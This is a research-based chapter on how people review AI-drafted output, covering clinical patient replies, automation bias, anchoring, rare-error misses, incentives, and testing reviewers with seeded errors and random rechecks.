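Correcting a draft sentence by sentence can leave in place a wrong idea of what the problem is or what the reader needs. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and wrote that she constantly felt sick. The AI drafted a reply saying that the medication might require changes to her diet. The physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

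A reviewer could have made the diet advice more accurate, shorter and kinder, but the reply would still have missed the point because those edits would have left in place the assumption that the drug was the cause. This is a reason for reviewers to read the patient's message and decide what the reply should do before they see the draft.

Drafts often give an answer where a clinician would ask a question. Seegmiller and colleagues at Dartmouth drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. They estimated that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of replies, while three small models with no special adaptation did so in 2%. The models proposed tests, treatment or other medical plans in 82% of replies, compared with 19% for clinicians. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* found that 52 of 139 drafted replies to general messages had shortcomings in how they gathered information.

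The Seoul experiment suggests that a draft can strongly shape the final text. The doctors' edited notes shared more wording with the AI drafts (0.83, where 1 means identical wording) than with the notes they had written by hand for the same cases (0.69). Most of that difference was harmless, since the meaning was similar in all the versions. But if a draft frames the case wrongly, the same tendency preserves the mistake.

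Even when a draft is framed correctly, editing it can take longer than writing a new one. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author of the Dartmouth study, estimates that a doctor who has to edit 75% of a message may do better to start again. He guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only when the doctor edits less than 30%. Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that the best drafts they tested would reduce editing by only 25% to 26%, which leaves a doctor close to the 75% at which Burdick thinks starting again may be better.

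However, that measure probably overstates the necessary work, because even using a colleague's reply as the draft would have reduced editing by only 24%. A reviewer who tolerates a colleague's style will have less to change. The estimate is also based on test sets of only 100 to 300 messages, and nobody timed a clinician.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* provides actual times, in median seconds:

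| | Before writing | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started with a blank reply | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Kept more than 10% of the draft | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| Started with the draft but kept less than 10% | 54 | 100 | 171 |

Taken at face value, a usable draft saved 4 seconds and an unusable one added 14, so clinicians would have to find about 78% of drafts usable to avoid losing time overall. The total times were too similar to support a precise figure, and the messages may have differed in difficulty. But the writing times show why it helps to decide early whether to use a draft. The reviewer can't recover the time spent reading it, whether or not they use it. Clinicians who tried to use a draft and ended up replacing most of it spent 100 seconds writing, compared with 88 for those who started with a blank reply.

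Clinicians turn down most drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes live systems in which clinicians used between 12% and 36% of drafts. The 19.4% in the New York hospital system falls within that range. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the median response there took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without. That comparison overstates the time saved, because clinicians presumably chose the drafts that needed little work, and it leaves out the time they spent reading drafts they did not use.

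The choice can be put as follows:

| Decision | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Accept | Nothing on the list is missing, the consequential claims match the source, and the conclusions go no further than the evidence |
| Edit | The frame and the main conclusion are right, and the reviewer can correct a limited number of errors from the source |
| Reject | The output concerns the wrong question or person, its main conclusion fails, or corrections would replace most of it |
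| Pass on | The reviewer lacks the evidence, expertise or authority to settle a consequential point |

A reviewer can apply these tests to each section separately, as the doctor did with the plan in the clinic note. After rejecting an output, the reviewer can write a new one or ask the AI to try again. A second AI draft needs a full review, because the system may have changed something that was right while correcting an error.

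### The decision buttons

There is little direct evidence on how to design the buttons for these decisions, so this advice rests mainly on reasoning. Accepting and rejecting should take the same effort. The two buttons should be the same size, appear in the same part of the screen and need the same number of clicks, and neither should be selected by default. The software should not require a written explanation or a corrected value only for rejections.

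The New York system let health workers start with the draft, start from scratch or use their usual reply screen. Declining a draft was easy, and they did so about four times out of five. Poor drafts probably explain much of this, so it does not show that these options improved anyone's judgement. Choosing to start with a draft is not the same as approving it, so the reviewer needs to decide separately whether to approve the text once it is final.

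Reviewers should give a short reason for each decision, which they can pick from a list. For an edit or a rejection, the list could include missing content, an unsupported claim, a wrong person or date, too much certainty, answering the wrong question, and style only. Keeping style separate prevents an organisation from counting a doctor's preference for shorter sentences as an AI error. For an acceptance, the reviewer could note what they compared the output with, such as the recording or the patient's record. Accepting then takes about as much effort as editing or rejecting, and later readers can see what the approval covers.

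The list of reasons has to be short. Physicians at Davis took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form on error types and severity, which would add almost 13 minutes a day for 20 notes. It is better for reviewers to fill in a full form for only a sample of notes and use a single click for the rest. In New York, use of drafts rose from 12% to 20% as staff refined the AI's instructions, and they could learn what to refine next by reading the reasons for rejection.

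The button for passing an output on should send it to a named person or a staffed queue, along with the source material and the question the reviewer could not settle. Nobody should be able to use the output until the second reviewer decides. If the second reviewer is to judge the whole case afresh, the software should hide the first reviewer's opinion until the second has recorded one, because seeing the first opinion can bias the second towards it.

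This button helps only reviewers who know that they are unsure. The least experienced doctor in Seoul left the invented splint in the note and may never have doubted it. For high-stakes outputs, an organisation can therefore send a new reviewer's decisions to a second person automatically. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and miss errors independently, together they catch 84%. The real gain will be smaller, because people with the same training who see the same screen tend to miss the same things.

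Reviewers should have to open each high-stakes output and decide on it separately, with no button for accepting several at once. If 5% of outputs are wrong, accepting 40 with one click lets through two errors on average and records all 40 as reviewed. Where errors do little harm, an organisation may reasonably release a batch without reading it all, but it should label those outputs as unreviewed and check a random sample.

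## Why reviewers let errors through

Even reviewers who open every draft and have full authority to change it can approve serious errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to common patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One had a typo in a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed the symptoms of a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

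In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the wrong drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician caught them all. Yet 90% said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the drafts containing errors unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and still left the error in.

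All the physicians had drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have made the same mistakes on their own. Someone who doesn't know the current vaccination guidance will get it wrong with or without a draft. The patients were also fictitious. In the live pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, by contrast, clinicians edited nearly all the drafts they sent. Biro and colleagues suggest several causes for the missed errors, including automation bias and tiredness, but their experiment did not separate the effects of each. Larger experiments have varied some of the possible causes one at a time.

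### The effort of objecting

Accepting an output usually takes one click, while objecting to it can mean finding the right answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether this extra work discourages objections. They recruited 2,784 US residents online to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a value for one year and one type of emissions, "according to the AI", though the researchers had prepared the values themselves. All participants had to mark values as correct or incorrect, and half also had to enter the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect.

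People who had to enter the right value objected less often. They missed more errors but made fewer needless changes. They judged 68% of the values correctly, compared with 66% in the other group. This small advantage disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for participants' age, attitudes and other characteristics.

The requirement seems to have made people object only when they were surer. Some may also have looked for the right value and found that the AI had already given it. Beck and colleagues' abstract makes the requirement look purely harmful because it mentions the missed errors but not the needless changes.

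When a missed error does much more harm than a needless change, it is safer to let reviewers object without supplying a correction. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct the ones the first group flags. They did not test this, but the first group would then find it as easy to object as to accept.

### The pull of the suggested answer

A suggested answer can influence reviewers even when they have enough information to see that it is wrong. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10, and then gave their own mark.

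In one version, four of the five answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested 5 was too harsh. In the other, only one answer was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that the 5 came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI grading system, then measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one.

| Average distance from the fair mark | 5 attributed to a colleague | 5 attributed to an AI |
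|---|---|---|
| Suggested mark too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Suggested mark too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

A teacher who kept the harsh mark of 5 would be 3 points from the fair mark. When the harsh mark came from a colleague, teachers' marks were still 1.38 points from the fair mark on average, nearly half of those 3 points. Attributing the harsh mark to an AI increased the average distance by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Goulas and colleagues emphasise a larger increase of 22%, based on an estimate of 0.30 points after adjusting for differences between the teachers. For lenient marks, the source made no measurable difference.

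Most of the error therefore had little to do with AI. The likely cause is anchoring, which also affects people who check a colleague's work. The experiment can't measure its effect exactly, because no group of teachers marked the exercise without seeing a 5. Some teachers might have given a mark other than 8 or 2 anyway, for instance to reward effort.

Hiding that a mark came from an AI would have removed less than a fifth of the remaining error in the harsh case and none in the lenient case. Hiding the mark until the teacher has recorded their own addresses the anchoring directly, but having people decide first also has limits, as the experiment with Chinese medical students showed.

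### Deference to the machine

The extra 0.20 to 0.30 points in the harsh case suggest some deference to AI, but the reason for it is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the AI's perceived competence. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than a colleague's, even for harsh marks, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

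Reviewers seem to form much of their trust or distrust in AI before they start a task. A week before the emissions task, 1,230 of the participants completed a seemingly unrelated survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes later missed more errors and were less accurate overall, while sceptics made more needless changes. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

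Brief experience with the system made much less difference. The AI's first three values were all right for half of the participants and all wrong for the others, but this had no meaningful effect on how people judged the next seven. Participants never learned whether their judgements were correct, so many of those who saw three wrong values in a row may not have noticed.

Deference is most worrying when no single output looks wrong. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen job candidates. In each of 1,526 scenarios, the participant read a job description and five résumés and picked three candidates to interview. The researchers chose work histories of similar quality and used names and memberships of student or cultural groups to indicate race. Some participants saw simulated AI recommendations that favoured white candidates, and others saw ones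 that favoured Black, Hispanic or Asian candidates.

Without AI recommendations, or with neutral ones, people chose white and other candidates at similar rates. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. This happened whether the AI's preference matched or contradicted common American stereotypes about race and status, so people were not simply using the AI to justify their existing preferences. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed the AI's bias.

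Because the candidates were similarly qualified, most individual choices were defensible. The bias was in the pattern across cases, which a reviewer who sees one case at a time is unlikely to notice. An organisation that relies on reviewers to catch such bias also has to compare the totals for each group.

### Errors that take knowledge to recognise

How many errors people caught in the emissions task depended heavily on the type of error:

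| What was wrong with the AI's value | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Altered digits | About 82% |
| A real value from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
| A value that broke one of the task's rules | About 31% |

Reviewers can catch the first two types of error by finding the right cell and comparing numbers. To catch the third, they have to understand what the number must represent. For example, the rules required a value to cover the whole company and to be an absolute amount, not a percentage. The experiment used only ten tables, so each detection rate is based on very few examples, but the gap between the last type and the others is large.

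The rules appeared at the bottom of every screen, and participants had gone through a tutorial. So putting the rules in front of reviewers, as recommended earlier, is necessary but not always enough.

A detection rate of 31% is worse than guessing, since tossing a coin would catch half of the errors. People who misunderstand a rule can do worse than chance because they are wrong in a consistent direction. Participants also did worse than chance on a table from BlackBerry's report, where only 21% recognized that the AI's value was correct. To judge it, they had to know the difference between two ways of calculating emissions from purchased electricity.

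Expertise alone is not enough either. Physicians should be able to recognise ketoacidosis, but only five of the 20 flagged the reply that mistook it for a stomach bug. A plausible draft can stop an expert from considering other diagnoses. Reading the patient's message before the draft, as in the routine described earlier, is more likely to help than extra medical training.

### When errors are rare

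People are more likely to miss something they seldom find. Psychologists have studied this effect mainly in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

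One kind of target can be rare even when targets overall are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 illegal items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Someone who reviews AI drafts might likewise become good at correcting dates but still overlook the one reply in a thousand that contains another patient's test results.

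The effect has at least two explanations. One is that people demand stronger evidence before they report a target when they expect targets to be rare. Psychologists call this a criterion shift, and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses it across many experiments. A reviewer who does this will miss more errors but also raise fewer false alarms, which is reasonable unless missed errors are very harmful.

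The other explanation is that attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. Mind wandering has no benefit that offsets the missed errors.

Some misses may be slips. People respond faster when targets are rare, and in the experiments in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), they often caught their own mistakes if they could change their last response. This suggests adding a short delay between approving AI output and releasing it, so that the reviewer can undo a decision. The delay would help a reviewer who notices the error just after clicking, but not one who never notices it.

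Trials in which errors are common can therefore overstate how well reviewers will catch rare ones. Suppose reviewers catch 93% of errors in a trial where half of the outputs are wrong, and then review a system that is wrong only 1% of the time. That system will make about 10 errors in 1,000 outputs. Reviewers would miss fewer than one of them at the trial's detection rate, but three if the rate falls to 70%, as it did in the 2005 experiment. That is still far fewer than the 35 they would miss with a system that is wrong half the time, so the lower detection rate is not a reason to use a less accurate AI.

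Most of this research used images, and checking a document against its source is a different task. Biro and colleagues suspect that their physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, but they did not vary the share of wrong drafts. People probably did better in the emissions experiment than they would in ordinary work, because four of the seven values that counted towards the results were wrong.

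### When the AI gets better

A more accurate AI also gives reviewers less reason to check its output carefully. Dell'Acqua sets this out in a simple model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer, and a careful check always gives the right answer but takes effort equal to C on the same scale. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance that the likelier answer is wrong is greater than C. If C is 0.1, a reviewer will check a case with a 20% chance of error but not one with a 5% chance.

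As the AI improves, more cases fall below that threshold and go unchecked. In the model, the reviewer makes perfect decisions with a useless AI, because they check everything, and with a perfect AI, because the output they leave unchecked is always right. Between those extremes, some errors get through, and a moderate improvement in the AI can lead to worse decisions. The loss is smaller with real reviewers, because they make mistakes even when they check carefully.

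Reviewers in this model let errors through because of their incentives, not carelessness. They weigh their own effort against their own reward, while the organisation or its customers bear the consequences of an error. A check that is well worth the organisation's money can still seem pointless to the person doing it.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications and decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. Test scores provided the right answers. Each recruiter worked without AI or with one of three systems, and the instructions stated how accurate the system was. The results below cover the last 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. They combine the averages for recruiters without AI and Dell'Acqua's estimates of each system's effect.

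| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Perfect | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% system spent about 50% longer on each application than those with the 85% system. This is good evidence that people put in less effort when they expect the AI to be right. The evidence that they also made worse decisions is much weaker. The difference of one percentage point could easily be chance. Recruiters with the less accurate AI did better on a second measure, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence, but that result was of borderline statistical significance.

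The figures give little reason to use a less accurate AI here, although Dell'Acqua concludes that organisations may sometimes get better results from one. Recruiters who had accepted every recommendation from the 85% system would have been right 85% of the time, compared with the 75% that recruiters achieved with the worse system. Those using the worse system spent an extra ten seconds per application but were about as accurate as it was by itself.

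### Time pressure

Lack of time is a plausible reason reviewers miss errors, but the evidence for it is weaker than for most of the other causes. Beck and colleagues cite research by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) in which people anchored more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. That fits the complaints of the NASA scientists who relied on AI drafts because they were short of time. Every participant in the hiring experiment had the same four-minute limit per scenario, so the experiment can't show how much the limit contributed to missed errors.

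More time doesn't guarantee a better check. In the emissions task, people spent almost the same time on wrong values (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds). Total time on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy before adjustment for other differences. After the researchers made that adjustment, slower participants missed fewer errors but made more needless changes. They may have spent some of the extra time doubting values that were right.

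In one of their later experiments on rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues forced people to respond more slowly, but this did not help them find more targets either. Reviewers still need enough time to compare an output with its source, but if a timer stops them from clicking "accept" for 30 seconds, they may simply wait without checking more carefully.

### When reviewers object too much

Reviewers can also be too reluctant to follow a machine. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters read in their instructions that the perfect system had been right more than 99% of the time, and they could test it on eight applications with feedback. They still rejected about 15% of its recommendations, and every rejection was a mistake. Recruiters with more hiring experience did worse with this system than less experienced recruiters, though they did better with the system that was 75% accurate.

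In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among tutors. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. They defined effective praise as specific and recognising effort instead of talent. GPT-4 also judged the praise and was right for 80% of the examples in the experiment.

When participants saw the AI's judgement without an explanation, tutors caught 34% of its errors and other participants caught about 25%. But tutors were less accurate overall (70% compared with 74%), so they must have rejected more of the AI's correct judgements, about 21% compared with 13%. In 100 judgements, tutors would catch about two more errors than the others but wrongly reject about six more correct judgements. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had always followed the AI.

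This is weaker evidence about expertise than it seems, because without AI the tutors were no better at the task than the public (70% compared with 71%). They were also much younger (22 on average, compared with 39). The experiment shows what can happen when trained professionals have no advantage at the particular judgement they are making. A specialist who knows more than the AI has better reason to overrule it.

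Distrust can also come from seeing a machine fail. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed humans. Showing reviewers dramatic AI failures may therefore lead them to reject more outputs without judging them any better. The aim should be to help reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones, because a general change in trust usually reduces either wrongful approvals or wrongful rejections while increasing the other.

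### Training and warnings

The hiring experiment offers some evidence that a short exercise before the work begins can help. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which increased the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job by 13%. The test uses reaction times to measure how strongly a person associates two ideas, in this case race and social status. Employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias.

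That may help when an AI's bias follows common stereotypes. If the AI is biased the other way, the same change would make people follow it more. The participants also began screening candidates soon after the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last for weeks. The experiment covered only one kind of bias, so it isn't evidence that general training in AI helps people find wrong doses or dates.

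Megalokonomou, one of the researchers who studied the Greek teachers, says in Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, "It’s not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong". She wants training to show teachers when their judgement is likely to fail, and her team is developing a programme. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes a registered trial that will compare trained AI guidance with untrained access to AI and with marking without AI.

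Her doubts about warnings are plausible, although none of these experiments tested a simple notice that AI makes mistakes. In the closest one, Dell'Acqua's, recruiters who were told their AI was 75% accurate took more time than those with the 85% system. The recruiters had also practised with the system and received feedback, so the number alone may not have caused the difference. Still, reviewers can do more with an error rate than with a general reminder. A list of the system's typical errors should be even more useful, because reviewers would know where to look.

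Training on rules that people misunderstand should include practice on difficult examples, with an explanation after each answer. Participants in the emissions task had only three screens of instructions and two worked examples, which was probably not enough to teach the finer points of carbon accounting.

### Incentives and breaks

Bonuses made no meaningful difference in the emissions task. The researchers offered half of the participants £0.75 on top of their £1.95 if they finished among the most accurate 10%. For an average participant, the offer was worth about 7.5 pence. It may have been too small, people may already have been trying their best, or some may not have understood the rule, which a bonus can't fix.

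Rewards may work better when the problem is attention. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduced the tendency to miss rare targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports a similar benefit from people's own motivation and from false feedback about their performance. An employer could explain who depends on the output and tell reviewers about real errors they missed. It could hardly give them false feedback for long without losing their trust.

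Any reward for reviewers needs to count both the errors they miss and the correct outputs they report as wrong. Reviewers paid for each error they report will also report more correct outputs as wrong, while those paid for each output they finish have a reason to accept everything.

Rotating reviewers between tasks, or giving them regular breaks, makes sense if their minds wander, but these experiments don't test this directly. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters worked faster in the second half of the main task and were about as accurate as in the first. But the whole job lasted about an hour, and the emissions task had only ten tables, so neither can show what happens at the end of a full day of review.

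Two people working together don't necessarily catch more errors than one. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried for helping people find rare targets. Having pairs search together did not work. The only method that did was inserting short runs in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also increased false alarms, which would be expected if people had begun to require less evidence. Placing known errors in a review queue could likewise help reviewers catch more errors but also lead them to flag more correct output.

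### Choosing reviewers

Reviewers who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors in the emissions task. They were also more accurate overall, but that result depends on how common the errors were. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 15% of correct outputs, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly rejects 10%. If four outputs in seven are wrong, as in the experiment, the sceptic is right about 76% of the time and the enthusiast about 73%. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptic is right about 84% of the time and the enthusiast about 89%. Even then, the sceptic is the better choice if missed errors are harmful enough.

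Confidence with technology doesn't guarantee that someone will review AI output well. The AI label had the clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or considered themselves good with technology. Monash University's announcement presents these teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious because the estimates for some of the groups overlap. The results don't justify excluding younger teachers from reviewing.

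Job titles can mislead too, as the tutors' results suggest. It is more direct to test candidates on real outputs, some with known errors, and compare their detection and false-alarm rates. The test should include both rule violations and wrong digits, and wrong outputs should be about as rare as they will be in the job. This makes the test long, because at an error rate of 5%, a candidate has to review 400 outputs to encounter 20 errors.

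## Measuring whether the review works

A test at hiring shows what a reviewer can catch, but not how much they will catch in routine work six months later. Most review software already reports figures such as the share of outputs accepted and the average time per review, but a careless reviewer can score as well on these as a careful one.

### Why the usual figures mislead

Suppose two teams each review 1,000 outputs and accept 99% of them.

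| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs in the queue | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 9 | 8 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 1 | 2 |
| Acceptance rate | 99% | 99% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 8% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 1 | 92 |

The acceptance rate alone is not enough to tell whether review works. A team with a good AI system and attentive reviewers can have the same rate as a team with a poor system and reviewers who accept almost anything. A change in the rate is just as ambiguous, because a fall can mean that the reviewers have become more careful or that the AI has got worse.

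Review time alone can also mislead. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who each get an AI-drafted brief with figures from three companies' filings. One compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Judged only on time, the second analyst did better. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. That pattern is a good reason to investigate, but reviewers also get faster with practice.

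Edit distance measures how much of a text the reviewer changed. Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients often use it, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. But in the edits Guo and colleagues examined, clinicians also turned paragraphs into bullet lists and moved a patient's surgical history under its own heading. Such edits produce a large edit distance without correcting anything. A small edit distance is just as hard to interpret, as the unedited clinic notes at UC Davis showed.

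Agreement between reviewers can look impressive when most outputs are fine. In an example from Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, two graders judge 100 outputs. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they disagree about 10, so they agree 90% of the time. But each grader passes 90 outputs, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

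kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Two reviewers who pass everything agree 100% of the time, so a high agreement rate doesn't show that they catch errors. Even a high kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, shows only that reviewers are consistent, since two people who misread a rule in the same way will agree.

A log of completed approvals doesn't show whether the review works. CoSLR is a research tool that drafts systematic literature reviews, which summarise the research on a question by a documented method. It stops for the user to approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report. For *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people, mostly students or researchers, try the tool for about 15 minutes in October and November 2025. A survey then asked how far they trusted the generated summaries and reports "without additional human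 checking". On a five-point scale, 22 people (35%) answered 4 or 5, 22 chose the midpoint, and 19 answered 1 or 2. Those who expected the tool to save them more time tended to trust unchecked output more, though the correlation was modest (0.30).

These answers don't show that anyone skipped a check. Islam and colleagues did not observe how people checked or measure how accurate the summaries were, and some participants may have thought the question meant checks beyond the three approvals. However, users can pass each checkpoint with a single confirmation, so the log would look the same whether they trusted the report or compared every claim with the papers.

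### Planting known errors

The most direct test of reviewers is to give them outputs the organisation knows are wrong. If they catch 45 of 60 seeded errors, their measured detection rate is 75%. With only 60 errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 63% to 84%.

The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors the reviewers missed. Suppose they caught 30 real errors during the same period. If that was 75% of the total, there were 40 and they missed 10. At a detection rate of 84% they would have missed about 6, and at 63% about 18. This assumes that the real errors were as easy to catch as the seeded ones.

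Real errors alone are usually too rare to provide a reliable measure of what share of errors reviewers catch. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 outputs are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

Few published tests have planted errors for human reviewers of AI output. The experiment by Biro and colleagues came close, because its drafts included four known errors. Its results provide a fair amount of information about the group but very little about any one physician, because someone who caught two of the four errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 15% to 85%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI agents' work at leading AI companies, although US rules require comparable tests in airport screening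 and clinical laboratories.

### What airports have learned

Many airports test their security screeners during live work, using a method called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray images of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. When screeners suspect something, they press a button, and the software immediately shows whether it planted the item. If it did, the screener must examine the bag again without the planted image, because the bag might also contain a real weapon.

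*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more of the planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the planted images measured a real skill. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the planted ones. Scores on planted errors are therefore better for comparing reviewers or periods than for estimating what share of real errors reviewers catch.

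Planted images may be easier to spot partly because some of them look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. About a third had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for items projected among loose belongings in a tray and 8% for items projected into bags. A misspelt drug name planted in AI output would stand out in the same way if the AI system never misspells anything.

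Planted images also become less useful over time. In the four-year study, the average hit rate rose even though the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognise the images. Either way, it became harder to tell good screeners from poor ones. The researchers needed 93 images per screener to reach a basic level of reliability in the first half-year, and 189 in the last. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

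### Making seeded errors fair

Recent tests of AI reviewers show how to plant errors in documents, although their detection rates don't apply to people. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was so basic that the models caught the errors easily, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best system then caught 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions.

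A test that contains only altered numbers would probably overrate reviewers. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) used a more varied test, planting 150 plausible errors in 30 AI-written programs, tutorials and scripts. Each item had one error of each of five types, and severity ranged from minor to critical. However, reviewers would normally meet fewer than five errors in one short document, and finding the first may prompt them to look more closely at the rest.

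*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) kept the error density lower by spreading 12 errors across three copies of each scientific paper. It used a fourth, unaltered copy to count false alarms. An organisation also needs unaltered copies, because a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score on seeded errors. The organisation must also ensure that no reviewer sees two copies of the same document.

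Seeded errors are best based on mistakes the organisation's own AI has made. The organisation can find these in reviewers' reasons for past edits and rejections. The source material must show that the planted statement is wrong, or the test is unfair. A second expert should confirm this for each one, because a reviewer who rightly accepts a correct statement mislabelled as an error will get a worse score. Litvak did not check all 100 errors by hand and admits to some unease about it.

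The airports' rate of 1% to 4% is a sensible starting point. At 2%, it takes 3,000 outputs to include 60 seeded errors. A higher rate produces a result sooner, but it takes more of the reviewers' time and makes errors more common. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and seeded errors make up another 3% of the queue, reviewers see about four times as many errors as they would without the test. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, so the test will probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in a queue without seeded errors.

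### Making sure they never get out

Planted errors can test whether reviewers catch mistakes in AI output. But if a reviewer accepts a planted wrong dose, the software could send it to a patient. The system therefore has to remove every planted error, whatever the reviewer decides, just as airport screening software removes a planted image of a gun when the test is over.

One way to test reviewers with planted errors is to keep the original output in a separate store and put a marked copy containing an error in the queue. The reviewer can't see the mark, but the release software blocks any output that carries it. After the reviewer decides, the software shows them the planted error and the original, which still needs a full review because it may contain a real error. Before the first live test, staff should try to release a marked copy to make sure the block works. After each test, they should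 confirm that every marked copy has come back.

Some systems make this impossible, for example because clicking "accept" sends the message at once or because other staff can read drafts awaiting review. The organisation should then run the test in a separate practice queue, although reviewers will know it is a test and will probably take more care than usual.

### Rechecking accepted outputs

Seeded errors cover only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. To find other kinds, an organisation can have a second person recheck a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted. If that person finds no errors in 300, the error rate among accepted outputs is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If 1% of them were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be only about 5%:

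0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

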